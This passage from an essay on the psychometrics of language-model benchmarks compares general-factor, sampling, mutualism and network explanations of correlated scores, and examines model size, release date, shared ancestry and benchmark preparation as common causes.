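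A realist could accept that the terms are useful and still deny that the benchmarks measure anything. An economic index, for example, is useful without measuring a hidden cause. Perhaps some benchmarks with "reasoning" in their names don't measure reasoning, in which case Borsboom's account is correct about them.

It is fair to demand strong evidence from realists, but they can provide it without finding a mechanism inside the model. If mathematical training raised other scores in proportion to their loadings, as the training test requires, that would be some evidence of a shared attribute, even if nobody knew how the attribute worked. Doctors had good evidence that some diseases were hereditary long before anyone knew about DNA.

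Borsboom objects that a network gives a term meaning but not reference, and that few if any terms in psychology have a network detailed enough to identify them. Freiesleben answers that psychological networks may lack detail only because people are so much harder to test repeatedly than language models. More tests would add detail, but they wouldn't answer Borsboom's point that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." If some other property accompanied reasoning in every model tested and had the same correlations with everything else, it would occupy the same place in the network, and more correlations of the same kind wouldn't separate the two.

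Researchers also have to decide what to revise when the data conflict with the network. Freiesleben mentions studies that suggest language models can be very good at reasoning and very poor at tests of working memory, which conflicts with the human network. Either the benchmarks or the network could be wrong. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since the methods for designing them are still immature. That is reasonable, but researchers who can revise either one after each failure will eventually get them to match. The match is good evidence only if it holds for new models without further revision.

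The two accounts may not be rivals. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar contrast between accounts of validity based on a causal link from the attribute to the score and accounts based on whether researchers can justify a given interpretation. They regard the two as complementary, with the first describing what exists and the second describing how we find out about it. A realist could likewise treat the network as a way to gather evidence for causes. Freiesleben partly adopts this view. He says that if causal structures exist, they will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. If they don't exist, agreement still partly justifies describing language models in terms of human psychology.

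The difference between the two accounts depends on which relations the network contains. A developer cannot use correlations alone to predict what else will change if new training data raise a model's reasoning score. Researchers could add tested causal relations, such as the effect of mathematical training on coding. The network would then include causal claims about how training affects scores, but none about specific properties inside the model. A modest realist could accept all of these claims and add only that training affects the different scores through a single property of the model.

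## How many small abilities can imitate one general ability

The idea that a single property connects scores on different tests comes from Charles Spearman. In 1904 he found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and even at telling musical pitches apart. The correlations also had a regular pattern, in which each column of the correlation table was roughly a multiple of every other column. One general factor would explain this. If each score is a loading times the factor, plus something specific to that test, then

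correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other

and the columns have to be proportional. Spearman inferred that such a factor exists and proposed "mental energy" as its source.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) cites the statistician David Bartholomew's point that the correlations are what we would expect if a general factor existed, but that some other mechanism could have produced them. Psychologists have worked out several such mechanisms.

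### Thomson's sampling model

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) credits the psychologist Godfrey Thomson with realising as early as 1914 that the data didn't require Spearman's interpretation. Thomson replaced the general factor with many small elements, which he called bonds. A bond could be a fact, a skill or a habit of thought.

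Suppose each AI model has N elements. The strength of each element varies from model to model with a variance of 1, independently of all the others. Each test uses a random share p of the elements, the same ones for every AI model, and a model's score is the sum of their strengths. The correlation between two tests j and k then follows in three steps:

- The variance of the score on test j is pⱼN, because the score is a sum of pⱼN independent elements.
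- The two tests have about pⱼpₖN elements in common, and this overlap is their covariance.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which gives pⱼpₖN/√(pⱼN × pₖN) = √pⱼ × √pₖ.

This is Spearman's formula, with √p as the loading. For example, let there be 10,000 elements, of which a mathematics test uses 81%, a coding test 64%, a science test 49% and a history test 36%. Mathematics and coding then share about 5,184 elements, and 5,184/√(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72. The loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and these are all the correlations:

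| | Coding | Science | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Coding | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Science | | | 0.42 |

Spearman checked for a general factor by splitting four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlations within each pair. If a single factor explains the correlations, the product should be the same for all three ways of splitting the tests. Here 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024, so the table meets his criterion exactly, although no general ability produced it.

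Predictions don't reveal the difference either. If we know an AI model's scores in the first three tests, in standard deviations from the average, the best weighted sum for predicting the fourth is

history ≈ 0.36 × mathematics + 0.17 × coding + 0.10 × science

and its predictions have a correlation of 0.56 with the actual history scores. Both the weights and the 0.56 follow from the six correlations alone. They would be the same if one ability had produced the table. If the strengths of the elements are normally distributed, the two structures imply the same distribution of scores in every respect, so no other analysis of the table could separate them.

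The match depends on having many elements. With 10,000 elements, chance differences in which ones the tests draw would typically move the 0.72 by about 0.003, compared with about 0.03 with 100 elements. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) states that the correlations can come arbitrarily close to those of a factor model. According to *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), Spearman's pupil Raymond Cattell remembered feeling "something near panic" when he learned of Thomson's result.

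Bartholomew and two colleagues later showed, in *Measuring mental capacity*, how to fit Thomson's model to real scores. They found it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two models give very different accounts of how the brain works.

The sampling model has difficulty explaining high correlations between tests. If all tests use the same share of the elements, the correlation between any two of them equals that share. The average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data would therefore require each benchmark to use about 73% of all the elements, and random error in the scores would make the required share even larger. It is hard to believe that a test of school mathematics and a test of common sense each need that much of the same pool.

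A related objection to Thomson's model comes from research on people. The model implies that narrow tests, which use few elements, should have low loadings on the general factor. Two tests that each use 1% of the elements should have a correlation of only 0.01. But van der Maas and colleagues report that some very narrow tests have high loadings, and Eysenck (1987) thought that experiments on reaction times made the model unlikely.

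### Skills that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they use the same elements. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that separate skills could become correlated by helping one another develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. They call this mutualism, after the biology of species that benefit each other, and adapted their equation from models of animal populations:

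dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ × (sum over all other skills j of Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a person's level of skill i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The first part of the equation describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a limit Kᵢ, with aᵢ setting the speed. The second part adds the help from other skills, where Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps skill i. Mᵢⱼ is the same for everyone, but people differ in their limits, growth rates and starting levels.

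Growth stops when each skill satisfies

xᵢ = Kᵢ + (sum over all other skills j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ)

so a person's final level depends on the limits and the help, but not on the starting levels or growth rates.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent of one another, so nobody had a general advantage built in. When they set every M to zero, the final skills were uncorrelated. When they set every M to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5, a single factor fitted the data well, and every skill had a large positive loading on it.

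We can check this result by solving the equations for the final levels:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × sum of all 16 limits)/1.05

Each skill depends a little on every limit, so any two skills correlate at 1.04/2.04 = 0.51. The general factor corresponds to the sum of the limits. One person may have a high sum because of exceptional memory, another because of exceptional language, and a third because none of the limits is low. The sum is the only quantity in the model that all three have more of.

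The pattern holds even when the values of M differ. When van der Maas and colleagues let them vary so that around 5% were negative, meaning those skills hindered each other, the correlations stayed mostly positive. When they divided the skills into four groups, with an M of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them, they found four correlated factors that fitted well under one general factor. Researchers often find this kind of hierarchy in human test scores.

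Some versions of mutualism can be detected in a single table. If the skills help each other in a circle, for example, no factor model matches the resulting correlations. But the version with equal M implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. The help also has to be weak. With 16 skills and equal M, the skills grow without limit if M is above 1/15.

In a further simulation, the sixteenth skill had the highest loading both when it strongly helped all the others and when all the others strongly helped it. A high loading therefore does not show whether a skill influences the others or is influenced by them. A developer who found that mathematics had the highest loading on the first dimension would not know from this whether training in mathematics would improve anything else.

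### Processes that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, make Thomson's idea of overlap more specific. They replace his random draws on thousands of anonymous elements with two kinds of processes. Tests draw on a limited number of general processes, which psychologists know mainly from research on working memory, and on processes that belong to one area, such as language or spatial reasoning. All scores correlate because tests in every area need the general processes. Tests from the same area also share its specific processes, which is why similar tests form clusters (Burgoyne, 2022).

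A simplified example with invented numbers gives both results. Each test uses nine equally important processes, whose strengths are independent and add up to the score. Six come from a pool of eight general processes, and three are specific to the test's area. Two tests from different areas share on average 6 × 6/8 = 4.5 general processes, so their correlation is 4.5/9 = 0.5. Two tests from the same area also share the three specific processes, which raises the correlation to 7.5/9 = 0.83. A factor analysis would find a general factor and a narrower factor for each area. The example needs far fewer elements than Thomson's, and it is easier to believe that most tests use six of eight general processes than that they use three-quarters of everything in the mind.

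Correlations between people don't show that any one person uses the same general ability on every test. Kovacs and Conway think evidence from brain damage contradicts the idea that people do, because injuries can impair verbal ability while sparing spatial ability, or the reverse. They admit that defenders of general intelligence can attribute such losses to narrower abilities below the general one, but find this explanation hard to accept.

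Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and doesn't reflect a general one. Van der Maas and colleagues don't object to using a general factor to summarise or predict scores, as long as nobody assumes it corresponds to a single process or capacity. An instrumentalist could take the same view of capability dimensions.

### Networks of questions

The Ising model, a rival structure from physics, can also produce the same data as item response models. It describes a magnet as a network of particles that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 2003 remark by the psychologist Peter Molenaar that the solution of this model corresponds almost one-to-one to the Rasch model.

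To use the Ising model for a test, let xᵢ be +1 if the answer to question i is right and −1 if it is wrong. The probability of a whole set of answers is proportional to

exp(sum of δᵢxᵢ + sum over pairs of wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

where δᵢ is how easy question i is and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between questions i and j. A positive link makes it more likely that both answers are right or both are wrong. Nothing in this formula stands for ability.

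In the earlier example, half of all AI models are strong and answer each question correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and do so 10% of the time. With three questions, 36.5% of models get all three right, 36.5% get all three wrong, and each of the six mixed patterns occurs in 4.5% of models. If there are instead no strong and weak models, but each pair of questions has a link of strength 0.523 and every δ is zero, the formula gives the same percentages.

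The general proof for equal links takes only a few lines. If every link has the same positive strength w, and s is the sum of all the xᵢ, then the links contribute exp(ws²/2), apart from a constant. For any s, this equals the average of exp(√w × z × s) when z is drawn from a standard bell curve. Inside that average, each answer appears in a separate factor, exp(xᵢ(δᵢ + √w × z)). So for a fixed z the answers are independent, and the chance that answer i is right is

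σ(2√w × z + 2δᵢ)

This is the Rasch formula, with 2√w × z as ability and −2δᵢ as difficulty. The derivation introduced the "ability" through a mathematical identity, without any assumption about the test-takers.

*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves that the same data can also arise by selection. Suppose test-takers are more likely to enter the data set if their answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. The answers will then correlate in the data set even if they are unrelated in the wider population. Each network of this type has a latent-variable version and a selection version, and all three give every set of answers the same probability.

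The equivalence holds only if answers are either right or wrong, and links connect questions in pairs and work equally in both directions. The match with the Rasch model also requires all links to be equally strong, an assumption Kruis and Maris call often unrealistic. Networks with unequal links correspond to item response models with several latent variables, so only a network whose links follow a few simple patterns will look low-dimensional. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) describes the equivalence between Ising and item response models as broad.

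Abilities must also have the right distribution among test-takers, which in the derivation above is a bell curve reshaped by the properties of the questions. The example with strong and weak models doesn't meet this condition. A network matched it for three questions, but no network of pairwise links gives the same probabilities for four. With enough data, a researcher could therefore rule out some networks, just as they can rule out some item response models. But whenever a network fits, a model with latent variables fits equally well.

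### Could language models work like this?

Krakauer applies the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to language models. He separates "psychometric g", the first principal component of a table of scores, from "psychological g", a cause of the correlations among the scores. Under theories of sampling, mutualism and process overlap, psychometric g exists without psychological g. Krakauer suggests that the correlations among benchmarks would be closer to a causal g if they came from a mechanism the models share, such as their architecture or their training to predict text, and closer to a merely statistical g if they came from overlapping training data or from newer models being better.

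This division doesn't quite work, because an architecture that all the models share can't explain why some score higher than others. The explanation depends on which properties differ between models, and whether there is one such property or many.

We can only speculate about how the three theories might apply to language models. Process overlap looks the most plausible. Benchmarks in almost every subject require following instructions exactly and keeping track of a long calculation, so a model that is bad at either would lose points on all of them. These could still be separate properties that the same benchmarks happen to require. Mutualism would have to happen during training, for instance if learning to program made it easier to learn mathematics. The theory's limits could then represent how much good training material a developer has for each subject. Even if developers' strengths in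 different subjects were unrelated at first, their models' final scores would correlate.

The Ising model is harder to take literally. If researchers ask each question in a new session, a right answer to one question can't cause a right answer to the next. The model's links between answers would have to summarise something that happened in training.

All three theories also assume that elements, limits or processes vary independently. They may not vary independently among language models, since a larger model probably has more of nearly everything. The scores would then correlate even without overlap or mutual help.

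### Real elements, and one ability in pieces

Realists can reply that Thomson only replaced one real cause with many real ones. In the example with four tests, the average element contributes to 2.3 of them, which means many elements count as latent abilities themselves. Tredoux goes further and argues that Thomson's elements are general intelligence divided into parts, because they produce correlations only if each one can help with any test, which Thomson assumed from the start.

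This reply has some mathematical support. The correlation between a test score and the total strength of all the elements is √p, which equals the test's loading. Among AI models with the same total, scores on different tests are, on average, uncorrelated. The total therefore passes every statistical check that Spearman's factor would pass. It is also a property of the AI model, whether or not anyone calculates it.

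But the total doesn't cause performance in the way realists usually have in mind. If training strengthens elements that the history test doesn't use, the total rises and the history score stays the same. We can also learn almost nothing about any particular element from the dimension, since with 10,000 elements each has a correlation of only 0.01 with the total. A realist who accepts Thomson's model can still believe that latent abilities exist, but not that the dimension corresponds to one of them. This falls short even of modest realism, unless we count the total itself as an ability.

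Realists can also argue that one ability is a simpler explanation. The mutualism model with 16 skills has 240 values of M, and estimating them all would not reduce the data to fewer numbers. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that many of these values could be equal or zero, and that a known mechanism is better than a mysterious latent variable. They argue that if we have independent reasons to think that skills help one another, we have to take mutualism seriously however many values it has.

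### Evidence from outside a single table

The structures fit a table of scores from one moment equally well, but they predict different results when a system develops or when someone changes it.

Mutualism predicts that skills are nearly uncorrelated at first and become correlated as they grow. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor grew slightly stronger up to the age of about ten, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from age groups taking different numbers of tests. The study therefore didn't confirm mutualism, though it notes important limitations. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by comparing many models after equal amounts of training and checking whether the correlations between benchmarks rise as training continues.

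Deliberate changes to a system could be even more informative, but only if they are narrow. Suppose training strengthens 100 of the 10,000 elements, chosen at random, by one standard deviation each. On average, the scores in mathematics, coding, science and history rise by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, in proportion to their loadings. One general ability would produce the same result. The test with extra mathematical training therefore can't rule out Thomson's model if the training improves a broad mixture of small skills, even if the other scores rise in proportion to their loadings.

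Now suppose that only mathematics and coding use the 100 elements. Mathematics scores rise by 1.11 standard deviations and coding scores by 1.25, while science and history scores don't change. A different narrow course of training would raise a different combination of scores, so researchers would need to try many kinds of narrow training and see whether the proportions between the gains stay the same or change each time.

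*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* tentatively suggests another test, based on expected scores, which are a test-taker's averages over many attempts. In a model with one factor and only random error besides, the expected scores of all test-takers lie on a straight line. Thomson's model doesn't require this. Researchers could estimate language models' expected scores by repeating the tests. Expected scores off the line would count against a pure one-factor model but not against Spearman's, because he allowed each test its own specific factor, which could be a stable skill rather than error.

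Researchers can also damage a system and see which scores fall. If performance on every test depends mostly on one general ability, damaging that ability should lower every score. Critics of sampling theory say the theory also predicts general losses, because most tests use many of the same elements. Under mutualism, skills may have depended on one another only while they were developing, so an injury can destroy one and leave the others intact. Brain injuries happen by accident and are hard to compare, but researchers with access to a language model's weights can switch off one small part at a time and run the same benchmarks after each change.

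## Model size, release date and shared training as common causes

Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen steadily, so years with above-average bread prices tend to have above-average sea levels, even though neither affects the other. Elliott Sober uses this example against Reichenbach's common cause principle in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001). San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, quotes Sober's explanation that we feel no need for a common cause because the two quantities rise for separate reasons.

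Language models' scores on different tests rise over time, perhaps for separate reasons. For example, developers may have found more mathematical text in the same years that they found better ways to teach programming. Newer models would then be better at both math and programming, so the two scores would correlate across models from several years even if no shared ability linked them.

Philosophers disagree about whether Sober's example refutes the principle. Some defenders say the example only appears to conflict with the principle, and others say it makes no difference in practice. Reiss (2007) finds problems with both defences in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*. Researchers studying benchmark scores don't need to settle this dispute, because they can remove the upward trend and check whether the correlations remain.

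### Removing the trend

For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line predicting 19 models' scores from their release dates. He kept each model's distance from the line, which shows how well the model did for its release date. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), with the other three benchmarks in between.

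We can calculate how much correlation a shared trend adds. If date accounts for a share T₁ of the variance on one benchmark and T₂ on another, and both rise over time, then

correlation = √(T₁ × T₂) + √((1 − T₁) × (1 − T₂)) × r

where r is the correlation that remains after removing the trend. For GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, the first part is √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58. Krakauer found an r of 0.47 for this pair, so the second part is 0.18 and the whole correlation is 0.76. The trend supplies about three-quarters of it.

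That pair had the weakest remaining correlation. For GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, r was 0.90. All ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71. Krakauer compares this average with 0.82 before the correction, but the 0.82 comes from a set of eight benchmarks. For these five, the first component explains 90% of the variance, which implies an average of about 0.87 before the correction. The trend therefore accounted for somewhat more of the correlation than his comparison suggests.

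The first component also remained larger than expected by chance, both after the correction and among models released within a few months of one another. Release date therefore strengthens the positive manifold but doesn't create it. Date is a proxy for whatever developers changed between one model and the next, including size, rather than a cause itself.

### Controlling for size

Kearns studied the effect of size in a much larger sample, 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. He used their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as evaluating logical formulas, detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. For each subtask, he fitted a logistic curve that predicted accuracy from the logarithm of the number of parameters, with the accuracy of random guessing as its lower limit. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the subtask.

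He then subtracted each curve's predictions and correlated what was left. The average correlation among the subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue dropped by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold, but much of it remains among models with the same number of parameters.

Kearns suspects that the general factors in earlier studies were mostly stand-ins for size. Human test-takers have no parameter count, so psychologists never needed to include one in their factor models. His structured capabilities model adds it:

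- capability = weight × log(parameters) + a part unrelated to size
- score = loadings × capabilities + error

The structured model uses accuracies on a stretched scale that starts at the level of guessing. In an ordinary factor model of the unstretched accuracies, one factor accounts for 72% of the shared variance (the variance that all the factors together explain). In the structured model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including model size shows the dominant factor to be illusory.

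But the structured model includes size and uses the stretched scale, while the ordinary one does neither. Kearns fitted a version with the stretched scale but without size, which shows what causes the split.

| Scale | Size included | Largest factors' shares of the shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Unstretched | No | 72%, 16% |
| Stretched | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Stretched | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

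Stretching the scale split one very large factor into two large ones and a smaller one, and adding model size then changed almost nothing. In an earlier example, stretching the scale made a false second dimension disappear. The size of the largest dimension can therefore depend on the scale researchers choose for the scores. This is a reason for caution about the 72%, but it is not evidence that parameter count explains it.

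Calling the dominant factor a "proxy for size" is also too strong. Size explains 47% of the variance in models' positions on it, so more than half comes from something else. Ilić and Gignac found that size explained only 25% of the variance in their general factor. Splitting the dominant factor didn't separate size from ability, since size still explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest factors of the structured model. These factors can also correlate with one another, so a more general factor could underlie them.

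### Two sets of dimensions, similar predictions

Kearns also compared his model with observational scaling laws. He left out one subtask at a time and extracted five dimensions from the other 18, once with the structured model and once with principal components. He then fitted a regression from those dimensions to the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out subtask and used it to predict the top 20%. A third method used only parameter count. The average squared errors, on the stretched scale, were 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for parameter count.

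Model size alone was the worst predictor on all 19 subtasks. This counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which the dimensions just measure parameter count. But developers can train models with the same number of parameters on very different amounts of text, so a measure of scale that also included the amount of training text might have predicted better.

The difference between the other two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but about 70% of its advantage comes from one subtask, a puzzle about the timing of events. Without that subtask, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns's significance test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. Comparing them subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

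The first principal component always explained at least 73% of the variance, and the other four added little. The structured model spread the variance over several factors, which Kearns interprets as simple parsing, semantic intuition and multi-step reasoning. This result is useful for the debate about realism because a realist about the first set of dimensions would describe language models quite differently from a realist about the second, yet their predictions would be about equally good.

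Researchers can recombine a model's dimensions into a different set without changing any of its predictions. So if two methods find roughly the same five-dimensional space, we can tell from their predictions that the space contains useful information, but not which five directions in it correspond to abilities.

### Models with the same ancestor

Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are derived from the same base models. Developers took an existing base model and trained it further, merged it with another model, or stored its weights less precisely to save memory. A shared base model can therefore be a common cause of the derived models' scores.

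Suppose half the models in a table descend from a base that scores 40 in both coding and history, and the other half from a base that scores 60 in both. Further training shifts each score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5. Coding and history scores then have a correlation of 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 across all the models, but zero among models with the same base.

Adding a thousand more descendants of each base would make the 0.8 look very precise, but the correlation would still depend on two base models. If one base had been better at coding and the other at history, it would have been −0.8. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this pseudo-replication, which makes estimates look more certain than they are and gives the largest families too much influence. This matters for Kearns's study and for Ilić and Gignac's because both used this leaderboard,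 although Ilić and Gignac removed many near-duplicates.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, dealt with ancestry by treating the base model as a common cause and controlling for it. They used more than 1,500 models from the same leaderboard and their scores on six benchmarks. They found three capabilities in a causal order:

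general problem-solving → instruction following → mathematical reasoning

This claim is much stronger than the one in a factor model. It implies that improving a model's instruction following would also improve its mathematics, while improving only its mathematics would leave instruction following unchanged. Jin and colleagues inferred the causal arrows from existing scores and did not retrain any models, which they note would be very expensive.

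Correlations alone can't show the direction of an arrow between two capabilities, so the method needs more information. It includes independent component analysis, which tries to separate the scores into fully independent influences, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Many separations work equally well if the influences are normally distributed, but essentially only one works if they aren't. In that case, the way the influences combine can show which capability affects which.

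The causal conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- Every score is a weighted sum of the same few capabilities.
- The capabilities affect one another linearly and only in one direction.
- The separate influences on the capabilities are independent and, with at most one exception, not normally distributed.
- After controlling for the base model, no other common cause connects the capabilities.

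Jin and colleagues' method is guaranteed to recover the true structure only if its assumptions hold exactly, and the last one is especially doubtful. If two developers start from the same base model but one has more money, better data and more experience, that developer's model may improve in both instruction following and mathematics without either improvement causing the other. The second assumption rules out mutualism, where skills help each other.

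The arrow from instruction following to mathematics may also result from how the answers are marked. If a marking program accepts answers only in a certain format, a model that ignores the format loses points for correct mathematics. Better instruction following would then raise the mathematics score without improving mathematical reasoning. Researchers could check this by having people mark a sample of the answers.

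### Separating the sources of variation

Hardy and colleagues propose estimating several of these influences together. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard and divided the variation in scores among the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, its architecture and the kind of further training it received. Contributors accounted for about 9%, more than either architecture or further training. Variation linked to size came to about 40%.

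The 9% shows that a model's scores are related to who submitted it, as we would expect if some of the correlation comes from developers' habits. It isn't a measure of the contributors' skill, because Hardy and colleagues use "contributor" as a category in the leaderboard's records, and that category also reflects differences in documentation, in whether a model is still available and in unrecorded training.

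They also measured how consistent the effect of size is:

reliability = β²/(β² + V)

Here β is the average gain from a tenfold increase in parameters, and V is the variance of that gain across benchmarks, contributors and the other categories. For raw scores, the reliability is 0.53, so an average gain of 10 points would have a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.97 for the effect of size on a latent general factor.

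Size may have such a steady relation to the general factor because it works through a general ability, as a realist might say, but some of the steadiness is probably automatic. Size helps on some benchmarks much more than on others, which lowers the reliability for raw scores. There is only one general factor, so differences between benchmarks can't make its relation to size look inconsistent. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for scaling laws that allow for differences between model families and between benchmarks, instead of one simple curve for everything.

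Another result from Hardy and colleagues shows how little prediction can reveal about a general factor. They compared six possible structures by how well each predicted held-out answers and reproduced the correlations among questions. One structure had a separate, unconnected factor for each of the six benchmarks, and another added a general factor to these six. Both predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, but the one without a general factor reproduced the correlations clearly worse, with a misfit of 0.09 compared with 0.05.

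This makes sense because a model's other answers on the same benchmark show how well it does there. The general factor is needed only to explain why models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Even in the best-fitting structures, some questions were more closely related than the factors could explain, so local independence failed in all of them.

### Training on the same data for the same tests

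Unrelated models can also resemble one another. Krakauer notes that developers train on overlapping internet text and optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, while designers of new benchmarks know what current models can do. Psychological testing has no comparable feedback loop.

Shared text can explain the correlations only if models learned different amounts from it, since a correlation depends on differences between models. Developers do vary in how much of the text they use and how carefully they filter it. A model trained on a larger share of the internet has probably seen more algebra, programming and history, so it may do better in all three even if what it learned about each is unrelated to the others.

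A developer's effort could also be a common cause. If one developer prepares its models thoroughly for every popular benchmark, by collecting similar questions and training on the answer formats, and another doesn't, the first developer's models will score higher on all of these benchmarks. The common cause is the company's decision to prepare, and the models could have learned something separate for each benchmark instead of gaining one ability. A model that has seen the actual test questions may just remember the answers.

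Researchers can detect this kind of preparation by testing models on unpublished questions. If scores on popular benchmarks depend heavily on preparation, they should predict each other better than they predict scores on the unpublished questions. Researchers can also compare developers. If one developer's models repeatedly score much lower on unpublished tests than their capability dimensions predict, preparation is a likely reason.

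Kearns also mentions survivorship, because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. This selection probably doesn't create the positive manifold. If a company releases models only when their average score is high enough, a released model that is weak in one subject has to be strong in another, which makes the correlations lower among released models than among all the models the company trained.

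### Size as a rival to ability, or as its cause

A parameter count doesn't answer questions. If larger models do better, the extra parameters must change something inside them that helps them produce the answers. Realists can therefore accept everything in Kearns's data and say that size improves performance by increasing an ability. There are two causal diagrams to compare:

- *Separate routes:* size → arithmetic score, size → coding score, size → history score
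- *One route:* size → latent ability → arithmetic, coding and history scores

In the first diagram, model size explains the correlation between scores without a latent ability. For example, extra parameters might store more historical facts and, separately, more programming patterns. In the second diagram, size is a cause of the latent ability. Release date, training data or developers' effort could replace size in either diagram.

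If the second diagram is right, controlling for size removes part of what we want to measure. Suppose we want to know whether lung capacity explains why rowers who do well in one race tend to do well in others. Taller rowers tend to have larger lungs, so if we compare only rowers of the same height, they will differ less in lung capacity and the correlations between their race results will drop. This would happen even if height helped rowers only by giving them larger lungs, so the drop wouldn't show that lung capacity was just a proxy for height.

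We can see how well this fits Kearns's figures with a simplified calculation. Suppose one ability accounts for 64% of the variance in every score, so that any two scores have a correlation of 0.64. Size accounts for 47.4% of the variance in that ability, as it does for his dominant factor. Controlling for size leaves 0.64 × 0.526 = 0.337 from the ability and the same 0.36 of error as before, and the correlation falls to

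0.337/(0.337 + 0.36) = 0.48

Kearns found the same average. His subtasks differ a lot, so the exact match is partly luck, but the second diagram can clearly explain the drop.

The first diagram explains it equally well, without any latent ability. Suppose size accounts for 30.3% of the variance in every score, and a second common cause unrelated to size, such as the quality of the training data, accounts for another 33.7%, with each cause affecting each score by a separate route. The scores again have a correlation of 0.64, which falls to 0.48 after controlling for size.

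We can't use Kearns's structured model to decide between the two diagrams, because it assumes a version of the second, in which size affects the scores only through the five capabilities. Kearns also says that his data give no rigorous basis for causal claims.

### Data that could tell the diagrams apart

If size acts through a single ability, then

correlation of size with a score = correlation of size with the ability × the score's loading

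If model size affects benchmark scores only through a latent ability, benchmarks with higher loadings on that ability should correlate more strongly with size. For example, if size and the ability have a correlation of 0.7, benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 should have correlations with size of 0.63 and 0.35. If the second benchmark depended more on size than the first, size would have to affect it through something other than the ability.

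Kearns's results allow a rough check of this for five capabilities. Making size act only through them adds 14 restrictions to his factor model on the stretched scale. If the restrictions were true, the χ² statistic, which measures misfit, should rise by only about 14. It rose from 1,547 to 2,127, so size seems to have some effects that don't pass through the five factors. These effects may be small, since even slight misfit can raise χ² a lot in a sample of thousands, and an index that takes sample size into account worsened only from 0.062 to 0.068. Even a rise of only 14 wouldn't have proved that the second diagram is correct, because factors extracted from the scores also absorb effects that size has by separate routes.

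Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws predict target scores from capability dimensions without using model size, and one formula works for several model families. We would expect this if size acts through whatever the dimensions measure. Researchers could easily check this further by adding size to the formula and seeing whether the predictions improve. A large improvement would suggest that size also affects scores by another route. A small one would be harder to interpret, because the dimensions contain measurement error, and size can help correct it even if the second diagram is right.

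An experiment would be more convincing than either check. Researchers could train forty small models, one for each combination of four sizes and ten mixtures of training text, and give them all the same benchmarks. They could then measure how the scores change with size alone and with training text alone. If both raise the scores in the same proportions, that would be evidence that they work through the same property of the model. If larger models gain mostly in factual knowledge and better text helps mostly with reasoning, the first dimension in a public table probably combines at least two abilities that developers usually improve together.
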